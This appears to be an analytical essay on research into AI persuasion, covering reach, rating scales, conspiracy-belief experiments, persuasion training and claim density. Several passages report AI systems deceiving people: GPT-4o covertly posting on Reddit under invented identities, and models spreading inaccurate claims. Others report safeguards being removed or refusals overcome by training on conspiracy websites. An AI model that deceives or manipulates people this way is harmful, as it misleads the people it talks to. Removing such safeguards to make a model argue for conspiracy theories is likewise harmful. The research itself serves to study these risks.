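Suppose Asha moves each listener by 12 percentage points and Ben moves each listener by 6. If Asha has 100 conversations and Ben has 1,000, Asha produces 12 × 100 = 1,200 points of total attitude change and Ben produces 6 × 1,000 = 6,000. Ben has five times as much influence even though Asha is twice as persuasive in each conversation.

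Influence depends on how many people a persuader reaches and how persuasive they are, and whichever varies more will largely decide who has the most influence. The best group of humans in the Hackenburg experiment was about twice as persuasive as the worst, whereas one persuader's audience can easily be a thousand times as large as another's. Ben Tappin makes this argument in his essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Differences in reach may also explain why campaigns like video. David Rand told Gizmodo, in remarks that MIT News reproduced, that video might catch people's attention more often than text as they scroll, and so reach a wider audience even if it is no more persuasive.

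Each step of persuasion may call for a different skill. Much of a canvasser's skill must lie in keeping people from walking away. The Hackenburg experiment gave every persuader a paid listener, so the canvassers' experience at this gave them no advantage. If the experiment had also tested this skill, the canvassers might have ranked above the debaters.

Persuasion is also limited by how long its effects last. In the *Levers* experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp by their later follow-up, about a seventh of its original size. Four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, they gave its participants a new bonus to donate or keep and could no longer detect an effect from either AI or canvassers. A friend or colleague can repeat the case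 whenever its effect fades. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations with an AI would maintain the effect or whether listeners would tire of them.

The multiplication is harder to apply to actions such as signing a petition or voting. In the petition experiments, the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. If that is typical, a campaign that wants signatures or votes may gain more from reaching sympathisers than from being good at converting opponents.

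### The case that the laboratory flatters AI

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the hard part. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Producing the words with AI costs almost nothing, so most of the $48 to $75 presumably goes to getting people's attention.

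Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that AI's success in experiments has not translated into the real world at all. The essay draws on several kinds of field evidence:

- Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, a figure from Wesleyan University's media project. Republicans did about 90 per cent of the spending and lost badly.
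- Polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, according to the *Washington Post*. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls.
- One campaign told CBS News that 1.7 per cent of the voters its chatbots texted replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.
- OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

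The reply rate is the most informative of these. If everyone who replied had a full conversation and moved by 13 pp, roughly the laboratory effect, the average shift across all the voters texted would be 0.017 × 13, or about 0.2 pp. If only a seventh of that lasted, the shift would be 0.03 pp. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a *Science* news feature, reports a similarly low rate, with only 73 of 8,000 people (under 1 per cent) willing to talk to an AI about politics.

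The advertisements are weaker evidence. Making a video with AI doesn't use its ability to answer a listener's objections, which was its strength in the experiments. The polling argument is weaker still, because polls miss by several points for many reasons and the average presidential advertisement moved voting intentions by less than one point. The influence operations in OpenAI's first report date from 2024 or earlier, and the models have improved greatly since then.

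Tadepalli also objects that people who volunteer for a study may hold their beliefs less firmly than those who would refuse to talk, in which case the measured effect per conversation would be too high. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people who would not opt in may respond differently. AI led in 45 of the 49 subgroups they checked, but everyone in those subgroups had opted in. Firmer beliefs would lower the effects of human persuaders too, so the objection casts more doubt on the size of the effects than on the ranking of the persuaders.

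### Weak adoption and weak skill

Failing to get a hearing doesn't show that an advocate argues badly. Few campaigns have tried conversational AI, and those that did had little time to learn how to get people to answer.

Human campaigners would fail the same test. In *Hear This*, Monbiot (2026) quotes a meta-analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman whose best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising in US general elections was zero. Yet the Hackenburg team cites Kalla and Broockman's *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), which reports three field experiments, as part of its evidence that professional canvassers can durably change political attitudes through long conversations. If election results don't reveal the skill of human canvassers, they can't show that AI lacks it.

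AI has also done well in the field when people were willing to listen. Linch (2026) rates AI persuasion overall no higher than a median professional's, but describes one such case in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Researchers in Zurich covertly had GPT-4o post from anonymous accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. It ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users. It also lied, posing among other things as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. These invented identities gave it some of the standing that a known persuader has to earn, so the result overstates what its arguments could have done alone.

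People increasingly start the conversation themselves, which removes the problem of getting a hearing. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A shopping experiment suggests what could happen if such an assistant took a side. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had about 2,000 people choose a book. Random choice would have led 20 per cent of them to a sponsored one. With a search page, 22 per cent chose a sponsored book, compared with 27 per cent with a chatbot that did not promote one, a difference that could be chance. When the chatbot promoted the sponsored books, the share rose to 61 per cent, and it was still 56 per cent when a label disclosed the sponsorship.

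## Does the limit lie in the persuader, the listener or the scale?

In the book-shopping experiment, the share of people a chatbot led to a sponsored book could not exceed 100 per cent. Attitude ratings are also capped, so if listeners average 60 on a 0–100 scale, their average can rise by at most 40 points.

An audience's average score doesn't show which listeners have room to move up the scale. If every listener is at 60 out of 100, each can rise by up to 40 points. If six in ten are at 100 and the other four are at 0, the average room is still 40 points, but only the outright opponents can rise, so skill at firming up sympathisers would have no effect on the scores.

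### Two persuaders and two listeners

Suppose X and Y each talk to identical copies of a sceptic, who starts at 30, and a supporter, who starts at 90. X moves the sceptic up 20 points and the supporter up 2. Y moves the sceptic up 12 and the supporter up 8. Here is how they compare on five measures.

| Yardstick | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in points | 11 | 10 | X |
| Average share of each listener's room | 24% | 49% | Y |
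| Share of the two listeners' pooled room | 27.5% | 25% | X |
| Average gain in log-odds | 0.55 | 1.11 | Y |
| Share of unconvinced listeners brought to 50 or above | 100% | 0% | X |

The sceptic has 70 points of room and the supporter has 10. X used 20 of the 70 (29 per cent) and 2 of the 10 (20 per cent), which averages 24 per cent. Y used 12 of the 70 (17 per cent) and 8 of the 10 (80 per cent), which averages 49 per cent. This average counts the supporter's 10 points as much as the sceptic's 70. If every point counts equally, X is ahead again, with 22 of the 80 available points to Y's 20.

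All of the arithmetic is correct, so whether X is more persuasive than Y depends on the measure chosen. But some comparisons have the same result on any measure that doesn't rank a lower rating above a higher one. X is more persuasive with the sceptic, whose rating was 50 after hearing X and 42 after hearing Y. Y is more persuasive with the supporter for the same reason.

The scale alone can therefore shrink a persuader's lead among supporters, but it is much less likely to put someone else ahead, provided the listeners in each comparison start at the same point on it. With many listeners, the ranking can also depend on how their shifts are combined into one score. Even with identical audiences, a persuader who moves a few people a long way can score higher than one who moves many people slightly under one method and lower under another.

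### What each yardstick assumes

Using raw points assumes that a step from 30 to 40 is the same size as a step from 90 to 100. Coppock (2019) gives some support for this in *Persuasion in Parallel*, arguing that everyone responds to persuasive information by moving in the same direction by about the same amount. If "amount" means points, raw points are a reasonable measure, at least away from the ends of the scale.

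But equal steps on a rating scale need not be equal changes of mind. Suppose someone rates how likely a claim is to be true, then learns a fact that is three times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. By the rules of probability, the odds should triple. A person at 50 per cent has odds of 1 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. A person at 90 per cent has odds of 9 to 1, which become 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent. The same fact, given the same weight by both, raises one rating by 25 points and the other by about 6.

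Log-odds correct for this. If *p* is the rating as a fraction, its log-odds are

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and the fact adds ln 3, or about 1.1, wherever a person starts. That makes log-odds a natural choice for ratings of truth. The case is weaker for policy attitudes, because someone who rates bus lanes at 70 isn't 70 per cent sure of anything. Log-odds are also infinite at 0 and 100, and very sensitive close to them. If Y's supporter had clicked on 96 instead of 98, Y's gain with that listener would have dropped from 1.69 to 0.98, a bigger difference than X's entire average gain.

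The share-of-room measure oddly treats a move from 90 to 95 as equal to a move from 30 to 65, and it is undefined for a listener who is already at 100.

Economists often use the persuasion rate, which Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced in 2007. It needs a yes-or-no outcome, such as a vote or a purchase:

persuasion rate = (share who act after the message − share who would act anyway) / (1 − share who would act anyway)

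*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) explains that the persuasion rate excludes "preaching to the converted", because its denominator leaves out people who would have acted anyway. In the shopping experiment, 22 per cent of participants chose a sponsored book with a search page and 61 per cent did with the promoting chatbot. The effect was 39 percentage points, but the persuasion rate was 39/78, or 50 per cent.

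DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the arrival of Fox News on American cable television raised the Republican vote share by only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that received it. But their estimates implied that the channel had convinced 3 to 28 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience. Researchers often can't observe who saw a message, and people who choose to see it may differ from those who don't. The published version of *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* finds that the commonly used measure of the share persuaded often overstates the true share. This is less of a concern in an experiment that randomly assigns listeners and records who talked to whom.

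*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) points out that an average effect may be small because few people were open to persuasion or because the message worked on only a few of those who were. The persuasion rate separates these explanations by measuring the share of people not already giving the desired answer whom the message persuades. The paper distinguishes this "forward" rate from a "backward" rate, the share of people now giving the desired answer who do so because of the message. If support rises from 60 to 70 per cent on one issue and from 10 to 20 per cent on another, both effects are 10 pp. The forward rate is 25 per cent on the first issue and 11 per cent on the second, while the backward rates are 14 and 50 per cent.

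The persuasion rate draws a line between convinced and unconvinced listeners, and counts someone just below it the same as a bitter opponent. In the example, X wins because the sceptic reached 50. If the line were at 55, X and Y would both score zero. The formula also assumes that the message turns nobody against the position. If a message convinces 15 people in 100 and loses 5 who already agreed, the data show only the net gain of 10.

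Money and effort have no fixed maximum, so they can show differences between persuaders after ratings have reached the top of their scale. But a gift of £20 means more from a student than from a surgeon, and one very generous donor can decide the ranking. Experiments also often cap the amount. Participants in the Hackenburg fundraising study could donate at most their £1 bonus, so a listener who would have given £50 counted the same as one who would have given exactly £1.

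### AI's smaller lead among people who already agree

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of listeners affected the size of AI's lead over human persuaders. Only two clearly did, and one was how much the listener agreed at the start. AI's lead was 8.7 percentage points among listeners at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. The team suggests that the lead may be smaller partly because people who already agreed had less room to change.

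Listeners who started higher on the scale had less room to move up, and that could explain the whole fall in AI's lead from 8.7 to 3.7. If the 25th percentile was at 30 and the 75th at 70, listeners there had 70 and 30 points of room. The ratio of 30 to 70 is 0.43, the same as 3.7 to 8.7, so the lead would have shrunk in proportion to the room. But if the percentiles were at 45 and 65, the ratio of the room would be 0.64, and something else would have to explain the rest of the fall.

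AI's lead was 7.0 percentage points among listeners who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. One possible reason is that AI persuades largely by supplying facts, which have less effect on people who have already heard them. Supporters may also know the case for their own side better than opponents do. If so, part of the limit lies in the listener, and a scale with more room at the top wouldn't remove it.

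Listeners who started out opposed had plenty of room to move towards the stance. Among them, 48 per cent ended up supporting it after talking to AI, against 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. These figures somewhat overstate the persuasion rates, because some opponents would presumably have crossed the midpoint without any persuasion. If 10 per cent would have done so, the persuasion rates would be 42 per cent for AI and 16 to 27 per cent for the humans. AI therefore does better on this measure as well as on raw points, so its lead is hard to dismiss as a product of the scale.

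### Strong beliefs and committed believers

A listener at 90 on a 0-to-100 scale can move up only 10 points but down 90. The scale may therefore limit an advocate much more than the advocate's opponent. Whether the listener would move down depends partly on prior commitment, which the rating doesn't measure.

In experiments on conspiracy theories, the persuader tries to move believers toward the far end of the scale, so a lack of room to move can't explain a small effect. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only those who rated it above the midpoint and randomly assigned them to three rounds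 of conversation with the AI, which either argued against the theory or discussed a neutral topic. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, and in the first it showed no sign of recovering after two months. In the first experiment, 27.4 per cent of the treated group were below the midpoint after the conversation, against 2.4 per cent of the control group, which gives a persuasion rate of about 26 per cent. The headline result, a 20 per cent reduction in belief, is close to a share-of-room measure, because a belief that starts at 80 can fall by 80 points.

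These are the originally published figures. *Science* has since issued an expression of concern about the paper because the team applied its screening criteria inconsistently and a coding error added extra rows to the public dataset, according to Phelan in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The team's corrected data archive, posted in September 2026, covers 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and still gives a reduction of about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

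The team measured position with the belief rating, and commitment by asking how important the theory was to the person's understanding of the world. If the effect depended on how much room people had to move, it would grow steadily with starting belief, since someone at 100 can fall twice as far as someone at 50. The relationship was U-shaped instead, and allowing for the curve explained only another 0.2 per cent of the variation in how far people moved.

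The effect was smaller than average among people who gave their theory the highest importance, but it did not disappear. Their belief fell by 5.8 points relative to the control group, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 11.4. A machine-learning analysis of the same data estimated a somewhat larger typical effect of 9.7 points for people who called their theory "extremely important", still below the average for all participants.

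Two other experiments suggest the same. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had an AI fact-check the claims of 1,802 Republicans who endorsed theories of fraud in the 2020 election, and those whose denial was strongest at the start saw it fall the most. Some of that may be regression to the mean, because people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one next time regardless. Rand reports in *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* that, in an experiment with 1,224 American adults, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced belief in such theories, which are often closely tied to a person's identity. As in the political experiments, though, the most committed people may have been the least likely to take part.

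### Arguing for a conspiracy theory and against it

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared persuasion in both directions by having an AI argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant had named and was unsure about. They kept only participants who rated their theory between 25 and 75, which gave everyone at least 25 points of room to move either way. It also avoided comparing believers with sceptics, who differ in many other ways. The first of the four experiments used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all safeguards removed.

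Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference that could easily be chance. But average belief started at 55, which left room for a rise of 45 points or a fall of 55. The AI achieved 30 per cent of the possible rise and 22 per cent of the possible fall. It was therefore about equally persuasive in both directions when measured in points, but more persuasive arguing for the theory when measured as a share of the possible change.

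Counting large changes reverses the result. Belief moved by 40 points or more for 16 per cent of those who heard the case against their theory, but for only 7 per cent of those who heard the case in favour. The scale may account for part of this gap, because only people who start at 60 or below can rise by 40 points, and only people who start at 40 or above can fall by 40. If starting beliefs were spread evenly from 35 to 75, which would give the right average, about 63 per cent of people could have made the large move up and 88 per cent the large move down. Among those who could move that far, the gap would be smaller, with about 18 per cent doing so after the case against and 11 per cent after the case in favour.

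Listeners also differed in how far they would move. Costello and colleagues pooled the four experiments and estimated each person's swing, meaning the difference between where they would end up after an AI argued for the theory and after one argued against it. The swing averaged 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of people and 39.1 in the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, and frequent users of AI moved less. The swing also varied by topic. It was 38.7 points for the idea that 9/11 was an inside job and 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51. Everyone had started in the middle of the scale, so differences in room to move can't account for much of this variation. The limit on what a given persuader achieves must therefore lie partly in the listener and the topic.

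The limit can also lie in the persuader. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. The team then told the same model to use only accurate arguments. Arguing against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for them raised it by only 4.6. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. The scale and the kind of listener were the same as before, so the persuader's instructions must have caused most of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6.

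### Telling the three ceilings apart

When a persuader stops making progress, the limit may lie in the scale, the listener or the persuader. One set of results from one persuader can't show which. Researchers would have to look at where the ratings stop, then try a stronger persuader and a different measure.

| Source of the limit | Where ratings stop | With a stronger persuader | On a measure with more room |
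|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Bunched near the end point | Little or no further gain | Stronger persuaders pull ahead |
| Listener | Short of the end point | No further gain | No further gain |
| Persuader | Short of the end point | Further gain | Stronger persuaders stay ahead |

In the Hackenburg experiment, the limit seems to have been in the human debaters rather than in the listeners or the scale. Coaching barely helped the debaters, but AI moved the same kind of listeners further on the same issues and scale. AI lost that advantage only when it had to write at human speed and length.

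Listeners could also be moved further on conspiracy theories than GPT-4o had moved them. In the fourth experiment, which used newer models with no instruction to stick to the truth, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points and lowered it by 17.1, Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 and lowered it by 18.5, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 and lowered it by 25.3. All six changes were larger than any GPT-4o achieved. The comparison is imperfect because the listeners were about 12 years younger on average than those who talked to the standard GPT-4o, and the newer models wrote about twice as many words. GPT-5.2 usually declined to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points even when the model was instructed to raise it. This limit also lay in the persuader, but it came from the model's refusal to argue for that side rather than from a lack of skill, since it evidently could argue well.

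It's harder to show that a limit lies in the listener, because a better persuader might always turn up. About half of the initial opponents in the Hackenburg experiment still didn't support the stance after talking to AI. They had room to move up the scale, but no stronger persuader tried to convince them, so the obstacle could have been their commitment or the AI's shortcomings. The best evidence for a listener's limit would be several very different persuaders, such as a fact-heavy AI, a skilled canvasser and an old friend, all failing to move the same sort of person past the same point. Each persuader would also need more than one short conversation.

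### Why a plateau on one scale proves little

Suppose that ratings behave like probabilities, and that four successive generations of a persuader add 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 to a listener's log-odds, so that each improves on the last by the same amount. An experiment would record the following gains in points:

| Listeners' starting point | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
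|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 14.7 | 16.7 |
| 20 | 9.2 | 20.5 | 32.8 | 44.9 |

The same steady improvement would look different depending on who was tested. Someone who tested only supporters would see each generation add less than the one before, and might conclude that persuasion was close to its limit. Among opponents, the gains would be 9 to 12 points every time, with no sign of slowing down.

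The scale can also hide a real slowdown. If the first generation added 0.6 to the log-odds of a listener at 20 and the second added only another 0.5, the listener's rating would rise by 11.3 points and then by 11.6, so progress would look steady.

Other outcomes may or may not plateau when attitudes do. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 23.2 points, but the proportion of people who said they would publicly share a post promoting their theory rose by only 8.8 percentage points, which could have been chance. Behaviour can also change more than attitudes, as it did among the supporters who signed petitions although their opinions had changed little. Someone who already rates a charity at 100 may give it nothing, £5 or £50 a month, but if an experiment recorded only the rating, every persuader would appear equally ineffective with them.

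## Do AI systems have one general persuasive ability?

The four generations of persuader in the last example differed only in how much each added to a listener's log-odds. Real AI systems can differ in several ways at once, including model size, how much training their developers gave them, and how good their instructions for the conversation are. If AI systems have one general persuasive ability, the best persuader on one task should also be the best on others, whichever of these differences is responsible.

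### Size, training and instructions

Hackenburg's team tried to separate these influences in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models, which argued for a stance on one of 707 political issues. The team randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and whether it had information about the listener.

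The study measured a model's size by the computing power used in its initial training. Persuasion training came afterwards and took two forms. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In reward modelling, a second AI learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a listener's view. The second AI then picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn.

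| Change to the AI | Added persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in initial training | 1.6 |
| Reward modelling, open models | 2.3 |
| Reward modelling, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Instructions to supply facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

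Persuasion training raised a model's persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. Reward modelling raised the effect of one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 percentage points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

If general capability made AI persuasive, bigger models should persuade better regardless of who developed them. Among models fine-tuned for conversation in an identical way, ten times the computing added 1.8 pp. Among commercial models, whose developers use different and undisclosed training methods, the estimated gain was 0.3 pp, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, so size had no clear effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 pp, slightly more than the overall trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing.

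So model size helps, but training can matter more. We still can't tell from this whether a well-trained model is better at persuasion in general. An average over 707 issues could rank models reliably even if general ability had little effect on any one issue. Every conversation was also about British politics. Akbulut and colleagues similarly criticize earlier AI persuasion research, most of which tested persuasion about public policy on British and American samples.

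### Does persuasion training carry over?

The reward model, trained on conversations with GPT-4o, made Llama models more persuasive, so some of what it learned carried over from one AI system to another. But its training conversations drew on essentially the same pool of issues as the later tests. It may have learned which arguments work on particular issues, such as pensions or immigration, without learning anything that would help with an unfamiliar one.

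A smaller experiment probably involved more new topics. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B already modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they first trained it on conspiracy websites, which overcame the refusals. Next they trained it on pairs of claims and persuasive arguments from a dataset published by Anthropic. Finally they used preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two arguments.

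The researchers then had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether to abolish the penny or enlarge the Supreme Court. The issues came from another team's study, so their overlap with the training data was probably limited. Texts from the model with persuasion training moved average ratings by 0.18 points, compared with 0.10 for the model trained only on conspiracy websites and 0.06 for a neutral text. Preference optimisation had no detectable additional effect.

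Dalmiere and colleagues also found that differences between the five kinds of text varied by issue. This could mean the training helped on some topics and not others, but the analysis included the neutral text and GPT-4, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training. Oddly, GPT-4 moved people no more than the neutral text did, even though it had a persuasive prompt and personal details about each reader, and has clearly shifted attitudes in other experiments. The experiment was also not preregistered.

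The two teams also found different kinds of training effective. Supervised fine-tuning did almost nothing for Hackenburg's models, but it was the step that helped Dalmiere's. Dalmiere's starting model, which had just been trained on conspiracy websites, may have had more to learn. "Persuasion training" covers several procedures, and their benefits seem to depend on the model being trained.

Training can also carry over to new listeners. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a persuader trained against one simulated listener, the AI model Qwen3-14B, which it persuaded 52 per cent of the time. It succeeded 75 per cent of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5, neither of which was used in its training. With all three listeners, it outperformed persuaders that relied on prompts alone. The success rates may differ only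 because some listeners are easier to persuade than others.

*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that fine-tuning models on persuasion about harmless topics made them more inclined to persuade people, unprompted, on controversial and harmful ones. This training changed how often the models tried to persuade, but a model that tries more often doesn't necessarily succeed more often.

A direct test would be to train one model on, say, taxation and transport, and another on health and defence, then have both argue all four subjects with real people. If each model did best on the subjects it was trained on, the training would have taught skills specific to those subjects.

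### A lead over every group of people

In the expert comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues told six AI models to supply information, the instruction that had worked best in the 707-issue study. Across the two experiments that included debaters, AI moved listeners 13.9 pp relative to the control group. When the team pooled these with the canvassers' experiment, AI's effect was about 12.9 pp. This was 8.2 pp larger than the effect of random members of the public, 5.9 pp larger than that of professional canvassers, 5.6 pp larger than that of tournament winners and 4.6 pp larger than that of elite debaters. Compared with only the AI conversations in their own experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 pp, and by 4.1 pp after coaching.

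AI's lead held on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 subgroups of listeners. The team also estimated an effect for each human persuader, counting the coached debaters twice, which gave 318 estimates. The highest, 9.9 percentage points, was no higher than the AI average.

An advantage this consistent evidently carries over between issues and audiences. But it compares AI systems as a group with people as a group, so it doesn't show which AI systems are more persuasive than others. The ten issues also shared a medium, a type of outcome and a prompt, so the results don't show whether the advantage would hold if these changed.

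One of the team's experiments used a different task, persuading people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The persuaders were Claude Opus 4.6 and eighteen professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6 percentage points more of their bonus after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 points more after talking to the AI. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

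Claude Opus 4.6 did well at both changing attitudes and raising donations, but researchers told it which method to use for each task. For fundraising, they told it to explain what a donation would achieve instead of supplying facts about an issue. It had consistently been the best of the AI models at changing attitudes, but no other AI took part in the fundraising, so a different model might have raised more.

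Most of AI's advantage disappeared as its effect on attitudes faded. At the follow-up, a median of ten months later, AI still led humans by 1.5 percentage points (interval 0.5 to 2.4), a difference few people would notice. In the donation follow-up, AI led by 1.4 points, but the interval ran from −2.2 to 5.0, so its lead may have disappeared.

### Why earlier comparisons found no lead

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled twelve comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is no difference for practical purposes.

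Results varied widely around the average. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the spread between results reflects real differences rather than chance, was 76 per cent. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the AI model, the format (one message or a conversation) or the topic explained these differences. No single factor did, but together the three accounted for 82 per cent of the variance between studies, and conversations were more persuasive than single messages.

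This is weak evidence that AI persuasion depends on context. The combined analysis estimated six numbers from twelve results, and the team warns that it may have overfitted, meaning it may describe chance patterns in these studies. It also found that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4 once the other factors were held constant, which is hard to believe.

The age of the studies explains some of the conflict with the expert comparison. The search ended in May 2025, the newest model in the analysis was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message. Two of the other five came from a team that has since repeated its test with newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots raised support for lower, in-state tuition fees for unauthorised immigrants by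 an average of 20.3 pp, compared with 13.5 pp for a campaign video. The team's earlier experiments had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

High variation in the gap between AI and human persuasiveness doesn't show that AI has many separate persuasive abilities. The gap also depends on how persuasive the human opponents are and what researchers measure, and the seven studies differed in both.

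### Claim density as a general factor

If one property explains AI's success, the best candidate is claim density. In the expert comparison, AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. When it had to write messages about as long as the elite debaters' and take about as long to send them, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 pp to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

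Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in average persuasive effect. Claim density was measured on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling counts equally. The figure was almost the same for humans alone and for AI alone. After the team adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining gap between AI and humans was about 1 percentage point and could have been due to chance.

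The 707-issue study supports the same conclusion. Claim density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and 75 per cent among commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. Reward modelling also led the open models to make more claims, although it included no mention of facts.

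Claim density might matter because each claim adds a little, or because a long list of claims impresses people regardless of its content. Listeners may also differ in which argument would move them, and a persuader who makes 37 claims is more likely to include the right one without knowing anything about the listener. If so, making many claims would replace the skill of matching speech to audience that Socrates recommended, and persuaders might not need to specialise. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

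Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a fact-checking AI rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. It rated 62 per cent of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims as accurate when the model was told to use information, and 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 percentage points, and about 30 per cent of their claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

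Inaccuracy doesn't seem to make these systems more persuasive. When the team told one large model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Supervised fine-tuning made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. Falsehoods may be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. Listeners didn't penalise these falsehoods much. In the expert comparison, the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had lied.

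### Why this doesn't prove the mechanism

The R² of 0.89 is for 13 averages, and averaging removes most of the noise, so claim density explains much less of the variation between individual conversations. If the averages have a variance of about 10 and individual conversations have the noise variance of 200 from the earlier worked example, claim density accounts for about 8.9 of a total variance of 210, or about 4 per cent.

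The team also didn't randomly assign the number of claims, and groups that made more claims differed in other ways. The AI wrote longer messages, answered within a second and probably wrote more clearly than people typing under time pressure. Any of these differences could produce a high correlation between claims and persuasion. In a model that included both, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. This makes message length a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out qualities that nobody measured.

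The constrained AI is better evidence because the team did assign listeners to it at random, but the constraint changed both speed and length. A listener who waits 92 seconds for a reply has time to think of objections, while one who gets 294 words at once may not. Shorter messages contain fewer claims and leave less room for explanation and sympathy. With the constraint, listeners' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell about half as much, and it seemed more human to them.

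The length limit was imprecise because the models didn't reliably keep to a word count. The team reset the target each day to bring the final average into line. For example, if messages had averaged 60 words halfway through and the goal was 54, the target for the second half would be 48. To separate the effects of length, speed and number of claims, researchers would need to test fast and slow versions of both long and short replies, plus long replies with few claims.

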